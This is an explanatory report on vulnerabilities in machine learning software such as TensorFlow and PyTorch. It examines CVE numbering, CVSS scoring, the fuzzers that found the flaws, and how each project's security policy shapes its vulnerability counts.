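# Vulnerabilities in machine learning software: what the counts show, and whether TensorFlow and its successors have become critical infrastructure

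## What is the machine learning stack, and how are its vulnerabilities counted?

The machine learning stack is all the software needed to train and run a machine learning model, from the drivers that control graphics processors (GPUs) up to the applications that call the model. Most of it is ordinary C++ and Python with ordinary faults, such as a program that writes past the end of an array or a server that doesn't require a password. A fault is a vulnerability if it lets someone break a security rule that the software should enforce. Attacks on what a model has learned, such as an image altered to fool a classifier, are a different subject.

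Developers and security researchers list vulnerabilities in public databases, and the entries for machine learning software have multiplied since 2018. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, counted 407 by January 2023 for a single library, Google's TensorFlow, which is used to build and run models. What such a count means depends on how the software fits together and who decides what goes into the databases.

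### The layers, from the hardware up

GPU drivers are at the bottom of the stack and pass work from programs to the graphics processor. Above them, companies usually run each program in a container, a package that bundles the program with its libraries and separates it from other programs on the same computer.

The container holds a framework, which is a library for building and running models. TensorFlow and PyTorch are the best known. A model in a framework is a network of operators, each of which performs one computation on arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers call the operators from Python, but the arithmetic runs in C++ or GPU code for speed. Lai and colleagues measured about 2.3 million lines of C and C++ in TensorFlow and 1.2 million in PyTorch. The language matters for security because Python checks that an array element exists before reading it, while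 C++ mostly leaves that check to the programmer.

After training, developers save the model to a file. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) lists PyTorch's pickle files, TensorFlow's SavedModel, GGUF and Safetensors as common formats. All are binary, so a user cannot easily see whether the contents are safe. Safetensors files hold little more than numbers and labels, but pickle and SavedModel files can also carry instructions. TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers warn in their security policies that models are programs, so running a model from a stranger is much like running a stranger's code.

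Serving software, such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton, loads a model file and answers requests over a network. Orchestration software schedules jobs or connects models to tools and data. For example, Ray spreads work over many machines, LiteLLM routes requests to different model providers, and Langflow lets users connect models to other programs on a visual canvas.

Researchers also divide the stack in other ways. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) has a separate category for software that splits up and stores documents for a model to consult. The stack contains a lot of code however it is divided. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 projects, which list 4,664 other packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

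### One request, from top to bottom

Suppose a customer types a question into an insurer's support chat and attaches a PDF.

1. The chat application hands both to orchestration software, which extracts the PDF's text, looks up related documents and composes a prompt. The customer controls the question and the file, so a malicious customer can aim at the PDF reader as well as at the model. If the insurer has left the orchestration software's web console open to the internet, an outsider can skip the chat and go straight there.
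2. A gateway such as LiteLLM picks a model, attaches the insurer's secret access key and forwards the prompt. The customer's text passes through, and anyone who breaks into the gateway can take the keys.
3. Serving software receives the prompt over HTTP or gRPC, two protocols that programs use to call each other. It converts the text to numbers and groups it with other people's requests. An outsider who can reach this server directly also chooses the settings that go with a request, such as the length of the answer.
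4. The framework runs the model's operators on those numbers. The customer's input affects the values and the size of the arrays. The model file, which the serving software loaded at start-up, determines which operators run and in what order, so whoever made the file has far more control over this step than the customer has.
5. The driver sends the work to the GPU, and the answer travels back up. The customer has no direct contact with the driver. An attacker gets to it by first running code inside a container, or by renting space on a shared machine.

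Two other ways in open before any customer arrives: the insurer's engineers download a model file, and they install packages from public repositories.

An inference server without authentication is the clearest case, and attacking one takes little ingenuity. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), an attacker can use up expensive GPU time, steal or tamper with models and, where a workflow tool has a feature for executing code, run any program on the host.

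### Attack surface, vulnerability, exploitation, risk

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can supply input or make the system act. A vulnerability is a flaw at or behind one of those points, and exploitation is an attacker's use of that flaw. Risk combines the chance of exploitation with the harm it would do, and it differs from one owner to the next. The same flaw in a PDF reader matters a great deal to an insurer and hardly at all to a student who runs the software on a laptop with no network connection.

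A count of database entries includes only vulnerabilities that someone found, reported and got listed. It does not measure how many machines are exposed or how many attacks occur. Lai and colleagues arrived at a much larger count, 3,049 vulnerabilities, by examining more than 10,360 code changes in five frameworks alongside 443 official entries. Their search terms included "crash" and "out of memory", so much of the difference is probably bugs that no attacker could use. Even so, a project whose developers file an entry for every such repair will look far worse than one whose developers just fix the code.

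Vulnerability counts also miss some risks that come from how software is set up. An engineer who opens a program to the internet without a password creates a risk, even though the program itself may have no flaw to list.

### The basic kinds of flaw

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, such as memory beyond the end of an array or memory it has already released. In a framework, an operator often calculates a memory position from sizes that the model file or the user supplies. If the C++ code doesn't check those sizes, an incorrect size makes the operator access the wrong memory. This may crash the program, leak the data stored there or, in the worst case, give an attacker control of the program.

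Denial of service means making a system crash or stop responding. An attacker may do this with a single malformed request or by exhausting some resource. Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. In one of the discussions analysed in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), developers described GPU memory use that rose until no memory was left. Such a leak becomes a security problem once an outsider can trigger it deliberately.

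Remote code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. It is usually the most serious outcome, because the attacker can then read files, steal keys and move on to other computers.

Deserialization turns stored bytes back into objects a program can use. Python's pickle format does this by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can call almost any function. A malicious pickle file can therefore run its maker's code on the machine of anyone who loads it, without exploiting a programming error.

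A fuzzer finds flaws by feeding a program unusual inputs, such as empty arrays, negative sizes or enormous numbers, until the program fails. Lai and colleagues describe IvySyn, a fuzzer for machine learning frameworks. It locates the low-level code behind operators and feeds that code altered values of the right type. It then generates code that passes the inputs that caused failures to the low-level code. Fuzzers find crashes in bulk, but a crash alone does not show that an attacker could do more than cause the crash.

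### From a discovery to a number

The main public list of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. Anyone can discover a flaw, including the project's own developers, academics using fuzzers, and bug bounty hunters. To get it listed, the finder has to go through a numbering authority, an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. Many software makers are numbering authorities for their own products.

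The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the authority with the closest scope, often the software's maker, the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must judge the case and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another authority to act. MITRE handles requests for software whose makers are outside the system. It prefers that the maker apply, but accepts a request from the discoverer if the maker will not apply or cannot be reached. The number is reserved at first, and its record becomes public when the authority adds a description and at least one reference. The authority can later reject the record, for example if it is a duplicate.

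Some of the rules directly affect the totals. Authorities should give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix independently. Ten operators that each lack a size check can therefore yield ten records, while an integer overflow that causes a memory error yields one. A flaw in shared code gets a single number however many products contain it. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but an authority may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known, so a server that ships without a password may not be counted. An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. The CVE Program forbids authorities to accept or refuse a case solely because the product is machine learning software.

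### Severity, known attacks and forecasts

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies every CVE record. Its staff at NIST, the US standards institute, add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Since April 2026, they have done so promptly only for records that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

The severity score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything above that "critical". The scorer answers eight questions about the flaw. Four concern how hard it is to exploit: from where the attack comes, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether another person must do something. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability. Each answer has a fixed numerical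 weight, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the weights as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The base score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The eighth question is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component; if it does, a slightly different formula applies.

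This calculation doesn't account for how many people run the software or whether anyone is attacking it. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD staff also assume the worst when facts are missing, so a vulnerability that the software's maker announces without any details gets a 10.

CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw and researchers' demonstrations do not. The catalogue covers software and hardware of every kind and is short, with 1,484 entries at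 the end of 2025 according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). An entry is strong evidence of danger, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of safety, because the catalogue cannot include attacks that nobody notices or that use an open server with no CVE number.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It also gives a percentile that ranks the vulnerability against all others (GitHub, 2024).

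A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires US federal agencies to prioritize repairs by the exposure of the machine, KEV status, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives, but not by CVSS score.

### Reading one record: CVE-2021-29591

This flaw is in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. The table draws on GCVE's *Stack overflow due to looping TFLite subgraph* (2021), a database page that gathers the CVE record, the NVD's additions and the EPSS forecast.

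| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assigner | GitHub_M | GitHub, where TensorFlow's developers publish their code, acted as numbering authority |
| Dates | Reserved 30 March 2021, published 14 May 2021 | For 45 days the number existed without a public record |
| Affected versions | Before 2.1.4, and 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 before 2.2.3, 2.3.3 and 2.4.2 | The developers fixed version 2.5.0 and carried the repair back to four older lines |
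| Weakness type | CWE-835; NIST added CWE-674 | Standard codes for an infinite loop and for uncontrolled recursion |
| Discovery | Unknown | The field does not identify how the flaw came to light |
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.3 from GitHub, 7.8 from NIST | Both "high" |
| EPSS | 0.00262 on 20 October 2026, 17th percentile | About a 1 in 380 chance of exploitation within 30 days |

A TensorFlow Lite model consists of one or more graphs of operators, and the `While` operator runs one graph repeatedly as long as a second graph returns true. The format forbids loops between the nodes of a graph but, according to the description, the code never checked for them. An attacker could therefore write a model file that uses the same graph for both roles. Evaluating that graph then requires evaluating it again, without end. Each unfinished call takes up some of the stack, a limited region of memory, and the program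 crashes when the stack is full. Other malicious models make the program run forever.

GitHub's score of 7.3 is the sum of exploitability and impact. GitHub rated the attack as local, which the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines as meaning that the flawed component is "not bound to the network stack". It also rated the attack as simple, requiring low privileges and needing no help from another person. With the standard weights, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 1.83. GitHub rated the damage high for confidentiality, low for integrity and high for availability, so impact is 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 0.44], or 5.45. The sum, 7.28, rounds up to 7.3. NIST changed integrity to high and got 7.8.

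The confidentiality rating doesn't seem to fit the description, which includes a hang and a crash but no leaked data. On a device without memory protection, an overflowing stack might overwrite something important, but that isn't in the description either. Setting confidentiality and integrity to "none" in the same formula gives 5.5, a medium score. In Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29591 log*, the Linux distribution's volunteers classified the flaw as denial of service and not remote, but also kept its severity at "high".

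To use the flaw, an attacker needs someone to run the attacker's model on an affected version. That person might be a victim who downloads the file, in which case "no help from another person" is also the wrong answer. But the attacker would then need no privileges, and the two corrections together would leave the severity score unchanged. NVD's *CVE-2021-29591 Detail* labels GitHub's advisory "Exploit", a tag for pages that show how to trigger a flaw. Under CISA's criteria, such a demonstration is not exploitation.

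The attack stalls or crashes the program. An outsider has no way to supply the file to a phone app that runs only the model its makers shipped. If a company lets customers upload models and runs them all in one process, though, a single customer could take the service down for everyone, and do it again after each restart.

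## How have TensorFlow's vulnerability counts changed, and who found the flaws?

The CVE record for the looping TensorFlow Lite graph gives its discovery as "unknown", but TensorFlow's developers credit a team at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, in their own advisory on the flaw (number 80 of 2021). Nearly every advisory on their list includes such a credit, so the flaws can be counted by finder as well as by year.

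### Six years of advisories

| Year | Advisories | Qihoo 360 | Baidu | Brown University | Found internally | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2019 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2021 | 200 | 92 | 86 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 2022 | 170 | 20 | 3 | 42 | 39 | 66 |
| 2023 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 2021 counts by finder add up to 202 because two advisories credit both Qihoo 360 and Baidu, the Chinese search company. The table leaves out one early advisory that has no number. A team at Tencent, another Chinese technology company, reported the flaws described in that advisory and in all six from 2018.

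Of the 432 numbered advisories, 370 date from 2021 and 2022. The list ends with the twentieth advisory of 2023. TensorFlow's developers narrowed their definition of a vulnerability, so the drop in advisories does not prove that the code improved.

At least four CVE records for TensorFlow have appeared since then:

- CVE-2023-33976 is a crash caused by an integer overflow. GitHub reserved the number in May 2023 but did not publish the record, MITRE's *TensorFlow segfault in array_ops.upper_bound* (2024), until 30 July 2024.
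- CVE-2025-0649 is in TensorFlow Serving, the project's serving software. Certain JSON input can make the server call the same code over and over until it crashes. MITRE's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025) credits a researcher at the security company JFrog.
- CVE-2025-55559 appears in vuln.today's *Tensorflow*, a page that collects records from other databases.
- CVE-2026-2492 dates from 20 February 2026. TensorFlow loads plugins from an unsecured location, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-2492 Detail* (2026), so an attacker who can already run code on the machine with few privileges can gain those of another user.

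### The claim of exponential growth

Lai and colleagues wrote that TensorFlow's vulnerabilities had risen from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023, and called this "exponential growth". But the first figure is a yearly count, and the other two are running totals. Their chart has a separate axis for each series, with the yearly axis stopping at 200 and the running-total axis going up to 400. The 243 is the sum of every advisory up to the end of 2021 (7 + 2 + 34 + 200, counting the unnumbered one), and the 407 is slightly below the 413 in TensorFlow's list.

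| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advisories in the year | 34 | 200 | 170 |
| Running total at the end of the year | 43 | 243 | 413 |

Neither the yearly count of TensorFlow advisories nor the running total fits exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by roughly the same factor in each period. The yearly count grew by a factor of 5.9 in 2021 and then fell by 15% in 2022. Had it grown by the same factor again, 2022 would have brought nearly 1,200 advisories. The running total grew by a factor of 5.7 in 2021 and 1.7 in 2022. A running total cannot fall, so it would have risen even if the developers had published only one advisory in 2022. The paper came out in June 2024, after a year with only 20 advisories.

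The count rose sixfold in 2021, but that doesn't mean programmers made six times as many mistakes that year. Of the 200 advisories, 188 give no earliest affected version. A typical entry lists only "< 2.5.0", which suggests that the flaw was old, or at least that nobody traced when it first appeared. 108 of the advisories cover flaws fixed in a single release, version 2.5.0, and Qihoo 360 and Baidu found 100 of those flaws.

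### Why the totals differ

Lai and colleagues gave a total of 407 vulnerabilities, and *ConFL* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gave 432 in July 2023. Most of the difference comes from the 20 advisories that TensorFlow's developers published between the two counts.

Counts also differ because databases label products differently. Google, which assigned the CVE number for the TensorFlow Serving flaw, entered the product as "Tensorflow". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw under "tensorflow_serving", so a search for only one of these names can miss it. Counts can also include unrelated flaws. The TensorFlow page on vuln.today has only six CVE records, and one of them is for a flaw in FFmpeg, a separate program for handling video.

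The lowest figure for the busy years comes from Harzevili, Shin and colleagues' *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*. They searched TensorFlow's code changes up to September 2021 and found 36 CVEs, although the looping-graph flaw, published in May 2021, was already that year's eightieth advisory. They may have counted only CVE numbers that programmers had mentioned in the changes. They also identified 250 vulnerability fixes by reading the changes.

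The advisory list is an imperfect measure because its entries vary in how much they cover. Fifteen of the entries for version 2.5.0 describe divisions by zero in TensorFlow Lite, and most of these cover one operator each. A later entry covers "most convolution operators". Several titles also appear twice, such as one from 2022 about the SobolSample operator. A repeated title may be a duplicate, an incomplete fix or a second flaw in the same place.

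### The first searches

Researchers were looking for flaws in machine learning software before TensorFlow had any advisories. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that make a program give a wrong answer without any visible failure. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV, a widely used image library, recognized a face. Because ordinary fuzzers detect only crashes, they added code that crashed the program if it found no face, and they hid any crash that occurred while it was reading the file. The fuzzer then altered the photograph until the program crashed. One of the resulting pictures still plainly contained a face, but OpenCV no longer recognized it.

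This technique, called steered fuzzing, revealed seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in the malware-analysis tool Malheur, and one each in scikit-learn and libarchive. None of the seven was in TensorFlow, and three received CVE numbers.

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three frameworks, TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. They obtained 15 CVE numbers, all for third-party code that the frameworks use, and 11 of these were for OpenCV. Of the two that affected TensorFlow, one was for numpy, a Python library for arithmetic on arrays, where a function looped forever if it received an empty array. The other was for wave.py, which reads sound files, and it allowed a specially made file to hang a sample program that classified city noises. The OpenCV flaws could be much worse. The researchers used a malformed BMP image to get remote control of a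 machine running one of Caffe's sample programs.

They also explained why a standard fuzzer does poorly on a model. It keeps inputs that reach new lines of code, but nearly every image sent to a digit classifier goes through the same calculations, so the fuzzer has nothing to guide its choice of the next input. Tencent's 2018 reports likewise concerned malformed files, such as BMP and GIF images. The large counts came only after researchers began calling operators directly, one at a time.

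### Qihoo 360 and Baidu

Two of the first researchers to do this kind of work, Qixue Xiao and Deyue Zhang, were from Qihoo 360, and Zhang later helped to build ConFL, the company's fuzzer for frameworks. ConFL addresses the problem that operators reject most random inputs. Liu and colleagues first wrote tests by hand for an operator that calculates how best to split the data in a decision tree. Their tests stopped at an error message about a "hessian" dimension, although none of the operator's nine parameters has that name.

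ConFL takes the rules from the C++ source instead. It follows each parameter through the code, notes every check that could produce an error message, and creates inputs that pass those checks. A rule might require a list to have as many elements as another parameter specifies. ConFL extracted 1,519 such rules in the tests. Within the rules, it prioritizes edge cases such as zero, boundary values and very large integers.

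ConFL produced an input for the decision-tree operator that passed all the code's checks but contained a node number above four million. The operator used that number as an array index without comparing it with the array's size, so it read memory outside the array.

Liu and colleagues compared ConFL with Atheris, a Google fuzzer, by running 10,000 inputs from each tool on each of 1,266 operators. About 28% of ConFL's inputs got past the checks, against 5% for Atheris. ConFL found 84 flaws in TensorFlow, all of which received CVE numbers, but only 3 were critical and 13 high in severity. The advisory list credits Qihoo 360 with 154 entries, so ConFL probably accounts for about half of them.

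Baidu's share was even more concentrated. Of its 86 advisories in 2021, 85 credit Yakun Zhang, usually with a colleague. Zhang had a part in more than two fifths of all the advisories in TensorFlow's worst year. Baidu's researchers reported three more flaws after 2021, and TensorFlow's annual total fell. If Zhang had worked on PyTorch in 2021 instead, the two frameworks' records might look rather different.

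### IvySyn and the groups of 2022

The finders of 2022 were more varied, though still few. Brown University, TensorFlow's own developers, Qihoo 360, Singapore Management University, the University of Virginia and the Beijing Institute of Technology account for 138 of the 170 advisories. Brown's 42 were the most from any group, and its researchers had built IvySyn, the fuzzer that starts from the low-level code behind the operators. Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, describe how it works:

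1. IvySyn searches a framework's source for the C++ or GPU code that implements each operator. TensorFlow's developers write these implementations in a standard form and PyTorch's developers list them in one file, so the search needs no human help. It skips those that share data with other code.
2. It renames each implementation and puts a wrapper in its place, so that any call to the operator reaches the wrapper first.
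3. It runs the tests that the framework's developers wrote for their own use. When a test calls an operator, the wrapper calls the original implementation repeatedly with altered inputs. The test has already set up whatever the operator needs in order to run.
4. The alterations suit the type of each input. An array may get huge values, no elements at all or as many as 15 dimensions, and a piece of text may be empty or 300 characters long.
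5. IvySyn logs a number for each combination of inputs before trying it. After a crash, the last number in the log identifies the inputs responsible. A supervising program then restarts the test, and repeats this until the test finishes without crashing.
6. For each crash, IvySyn looks up the Python function that leads to the faulty implementation, translates the inputs into Python and writes a short script. Running the script shows whether an ordinary user of the framework can cause the same crash.

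The researchers chose the alterations in step 4 after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs and a set of PyTorch bug reports. They acknowledge that this may bias the search towards the kinds of bugs those two frameworks have.

IvySyn tested 1,159 implementations, 412 in TensorFlow and 747 in PyTorch, for up to 20 minutes each. It crashed 184 of them and wrote working scripts for 135 of the crashes in under three seconds. The two frameworks' developers confirmed and fixed 61 vulnerabilities, which led to 39 CVE numbers.

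In *IvySyn*, a post on his department's blog, Christou called the number of flaws found surprisingly large, given that Google was already testing TensorFlow continuously. A comparison with Atheris, which Google uses for this testing, helps to explain the number. On 308 TensorFlow implementations, IvySyn typically found 71 crashes in about nine hours. Atheris found 35. When given IvySyn's information about input types, Atheris found 59 but took about 85 hours.

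### What kinds of flaws they found

The titles of the advisories allow a rough sorting by type. Where a title mentions two flaws, the table uses the first.

| Flaw | 2021 | 2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory access out of bounds | 51 | 23 | 90 |
| Failed internal check | 16 | 60 | 77 |
| Division by zero | 46 | 7 | 58 |
| Null pointer | 33 | 8 | 49 |
| Other or unclear | 54 | 72 | 158 |

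Out-of-bounds access is usually the most serious of these. Using a null pointer, a memory address that points to nothing, normally only crashes the program, as does dividing an integer by zero. The last row includes integer overflows and many titles that mention only a crash or "incomplete validation".

An internal check is a line of code in which a programmer states something that must be true, such as that an array has a certain shape. If it is false, TensorFlow shuts itself down on purpose. IvySyn found a flaw of this kind in DeleteSessionTensor, an operator that removes a stored array. Its code called a function that checks the shape of the input and ends the program if the shape is wrong. TensorFlow's developers fixed the flaw by testing the shape beforehand and returning an ordinary Python error. The flaw has a CVE number, though an attacker could use it only to stop the program.

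The rise in failed checks in 2022 thus depended a lot on who was searching and how. IvySyn counts any abnormal exit as a find, and 56 of its 86 TensorFlow scripts triggered a deliberate shutdown. None of its 49 PyTorch scripts did, because PyTorch's code doesn't shut the program down in this way. At least 22 of IvySyn's 39 CVE numbers are for these TensorFlow shutdowns.

Christou and colleagues also examined how much harm the crashes could do. In TensorFlow, 78 of the 86 scripts could only stop the program. The other eight involved reading or writing memory in ways that an attacker might be able to control. One was in EditDistance, an operator that measures how much two sequences differ. It checked that the position for storing its result was not too high but did not check that it was at least zero, so an attacker could use a negative position to write to memory before the start of the array.

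PyTorch did worse on this measure. It had 19 crashes of the more dangerous kind, not counting four GPU crashes that the researchers could not analyse. One of the 19 let an attacker choose eight bytes and where in memory to write them. The paper gives CVE numbers for the EditDistance and DeleteSessionTensor flaws, but not for this one.

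## How far do the counts depend on what each project agrees to call a vulnerability?

TensorFlow's long list of vulnerabilities and PyTorch's short one partly reflect what each project's developers were willing to call a vulnerability. Both projects define the term in their published security policies, and TensorFlow's developers have narrowed their definition so far that much of their list would no longer qualify.

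### TensorFlow's old and new definitions

The older TensorFlow policy defined vulnerabilities broadly. A bug qualified if it made TensorFlow use memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way". Running out of memory did not count if the program exited cleanly. The developers already regarded models as programs and told users to run unfamiliar ones in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. But a crash in an operator still counted as a vulnerability, even if only the model's author could cause it.

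Under TensorFlow's current policy, a flaw is a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use that the developers describe as safe. Memory corruption in an operator counts only if an attacker can exploit it "through production-grade, benign models". The attacker therefore has to do the damage through data sent to a model that somebody else built in good faith for serious use.

| Case | Older policy | Current policy |
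|---|---|---|
| An operator uses memory it does not own | Vulnerability | Only if exploitable through a production-grade, benign model |
| A model crashes the server | Vulnerability if the exit is unclean | Not a vulnerability |
| A malicious input file causes wrong behaviour | "Likely a vulnerability" | Can count for eight formats, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV |
| Proof requested for memory corruption | Steps to reproduce it and an attack scenario | Also an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company |

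Copies of TensorFlow's policy show the old definition in November 2019 and the new one by May 2024. The developers' practice probably changed in 2023. That year's 20 advisories still include divisions by zero and null pointers, but on huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, two similar TensorFlow crashes are dated 31 March 2023 and marked "not applicable". Keras, a model-building library often used with TensorFlow, got comparable guidance on 22 February 2024, when *Security Awareness for users on Security Policy* (Joyce, 2024) added advice on untrusted inputs, untrusted networks and shared servers.

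### Five old advisories under the current definition

| CVE record | Flaw | What the attacker supplies | Would it still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-23584 | Use of released memory when decoding PNG images | An image | Probably |
| CVE-2021-29614 | Write outside an array when decoding padded raw data | A data file | Probably |
| CVE-2021-29608 | Out-of-bounds access in the RaggedTensorToTensor operator | Empty arrays | Only with an exploit through a real model |
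| CVE-2022-23559 | Integer overflow in TensorFlow Lite | A model file | No |
| CVE-2022-23565 | Failed internal check when loading a model | A model file | No |

The PNG flaw, which Lai and colleagues use as an example of memory errors in input handling, is the clearest example of one that would still count as a vulnerability. PNG is one of the eight listed formats, and a stranger can send an image to a service whose model is harmless. The attacker would still have to use the error to do more than cause a crash.

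The list also includes a flaw in decoding padded raw data. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29614*, the decoder copied at most a fixed number of bytes from each input, but then moved its writing position forward by that number times the size of one array element. With four-byte elements, it moved four times too far and soon passed the end of the array, so an attacker could write to memory at regular intervals. The flaw should still count if a production model decoded such data into elements wider than one byte. But that model would also have misread ordinary data, so its makers might well have noticed the bug before an attacker did.

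RaggedTensorToTensor is harder to judge. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29608* (2021), its code checked that one input array was not empty but did not check the others. The extra checks that could have caught the error do nothing in the released version. To qualify today, a finder would need a production model that passes an outsider's empty array to this operator, and then have to turn the error into an attack.

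The other two flaws don't qualify because the attacker writes or alters the model. In CIRCL's *CVE-2022-23559* (2022), multiplying the model's sizes gives a number too large for the variable that holds it, which can lead to reads and writes outside an array. This could be more dangerous than many flaws that do qualify. In Exploit Intel's *Mihai Maruseac*, a SavedModel with a duplicated definition makes TensorFlow shut down, so this flaw is also excluded as mere denial of service. The looping TensorFlow Lite graph would be excluded for the same two reasons.

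The effect would be large across the whole list. Failed checks, divisions by zero and null pointers account for 184 of the 432 numbered advisories. These bugs normally only stop the program, and most would need a model or program written by the attacker to trigger them.

### PyTorch's policy and its small count

PyTorch's *Security Policy* has exclusions that are at least as broad. It gives advice on untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed features, which spread a job over several machines, and warns that none of these topics counts as a vulnerability in PyTorch. Read literally, the policy excludes even an attack on a harmless model through a malicious input. But the developers promise to investigate all legitimate reports, so they may be less strict in practice.

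The exclusion of distributed features covers behavior that would be a severe flaw in most server software. PyTorch's distributed programs accept connections from anywhere, without authorization or encryption, and run whatever work they receive, so anyone who can reach the network can run code on the machines. The developers say these features are for internal networks only.

PyTorch's developers describe one way of loading untrusted files, the `weights_only=True` setting, as secure "to our knowledge". The setting restricts what a file can do when it is loaded. CVE-2025-32434, scored 9.8, allows remote code execution despite this setting. Such a flaw counts as a vulnerability even though the policy generally excludes untrusted models, because users were relying on a protection that the developers had recommended.

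By January 2023 TensorFlow had 407 CVE records and PyTorch had one. PyTorch has since overtaken TensorFlow in new records. Corgea, a security company, lists 45 PyTorch vulnerabilities, or 32 without repeats. Of these 32, 24 have CVE numbers from 2025, a year in which TensorFlow and its serving software received only a few. TensorFlow would therefore look far more dangerous than PyTorch in a comparison of records from 2021, but far less dangerous in one that used 2025.

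### Records that outsiders create

Some of PyTorch's new records describe very minor problems. CVE-2025-2149, an initialization fault, has a severity score of 2.5, and CVE-2025-2953, a local denial of service, has 3.3. Other 2025 records concern memory corruption through Python functions such as `torch.jit.script` and `torch.lstm_cell`. An attacker generally can't pass bad values to these functions without already running code on the machine or having supplied the model, and PyTorch's policy doesn't count problems that depend on untrusted models as vulnerabilities.

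Someone who finds a flaw can get a CVE number without the developers' agreement, so a few people can quickly change a project's total. Half of PyTorch's 24 records from 2025 have numbers in two narrow ranges, 46148 to 46153 and 55551 to 55560. The second range also includes two TensorFlow records. The numbers in each range were probably requested together by the same people, much as a few fuzzing teams filled TensorFlow's list in 2021.

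One of these records, CVE-2025-46148, covers a bug that made PyTorch produce incorrect results. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) traces it to PyTorch's compiler, which combines several operators into one to save time. The compiler assumed that a value was always positive when it could also be zero. PyTorch's developers gave the bug top priority and fixed it. TensorFlow has a similar record, CVE-2025-55556, which stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library* describes as random output from a compiled model layer. Bugs like these can do harm, but whether they break a security rule depends on how an application uses the output.

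Developers can object to a record without removing it from the totals. CVE-2021-35958 concerns a TensorFlow function that downloads and unpacks archives, and a malicious archive can make it overwrite any file. Exploit Intel's *The TensorFlow Authors* lists the flaw with a score of 9.1 and notes the developers' position that the function "is not intended for untrusted archives".

An advisory may still be counted after it has been withdrawn. Corgea's list includes CVE-2024-7804, a PyTorch deserialization flaw scored 9.8, under a title that begins "Withdrawn Advisory". Only four of the 32 records have a score that high, so a count that ignores the title gives PyTorch four critical flaws instead of three. Scores can also depend on the source, as Corgea's two entries for CVE-2025-2148 give 5.0 and 7.5.

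### Flaws without CVE numbers

A study can avoid relying on each project's definition of a vulnerability by applying a single definition to all of them. Lai and colleagues did this in their keyword search of code changes, and two of the researchers read and labelled the results.

| Project | Vulnerabilities identified from code changes | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
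| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 3,049 | 443 |

By this measure TensorFlow's lead over PyTorch shrinks from 407 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The true ratio may be even lower, because Lai and colleagues refined their search words by testing them on TensorFlow's advisories, and PyTorch's developers may describe similar repairs in other words. The search also covered only pull requests (proposed code changes) that GitHub showed as merged. It matched 8.7% of TensorFlow's pull requests and 0.5% of PyTorch's. PyTorch's developers merge code through a bot, and if GitHub listed some of those requests as closed instead of merged, the search would have missed them.

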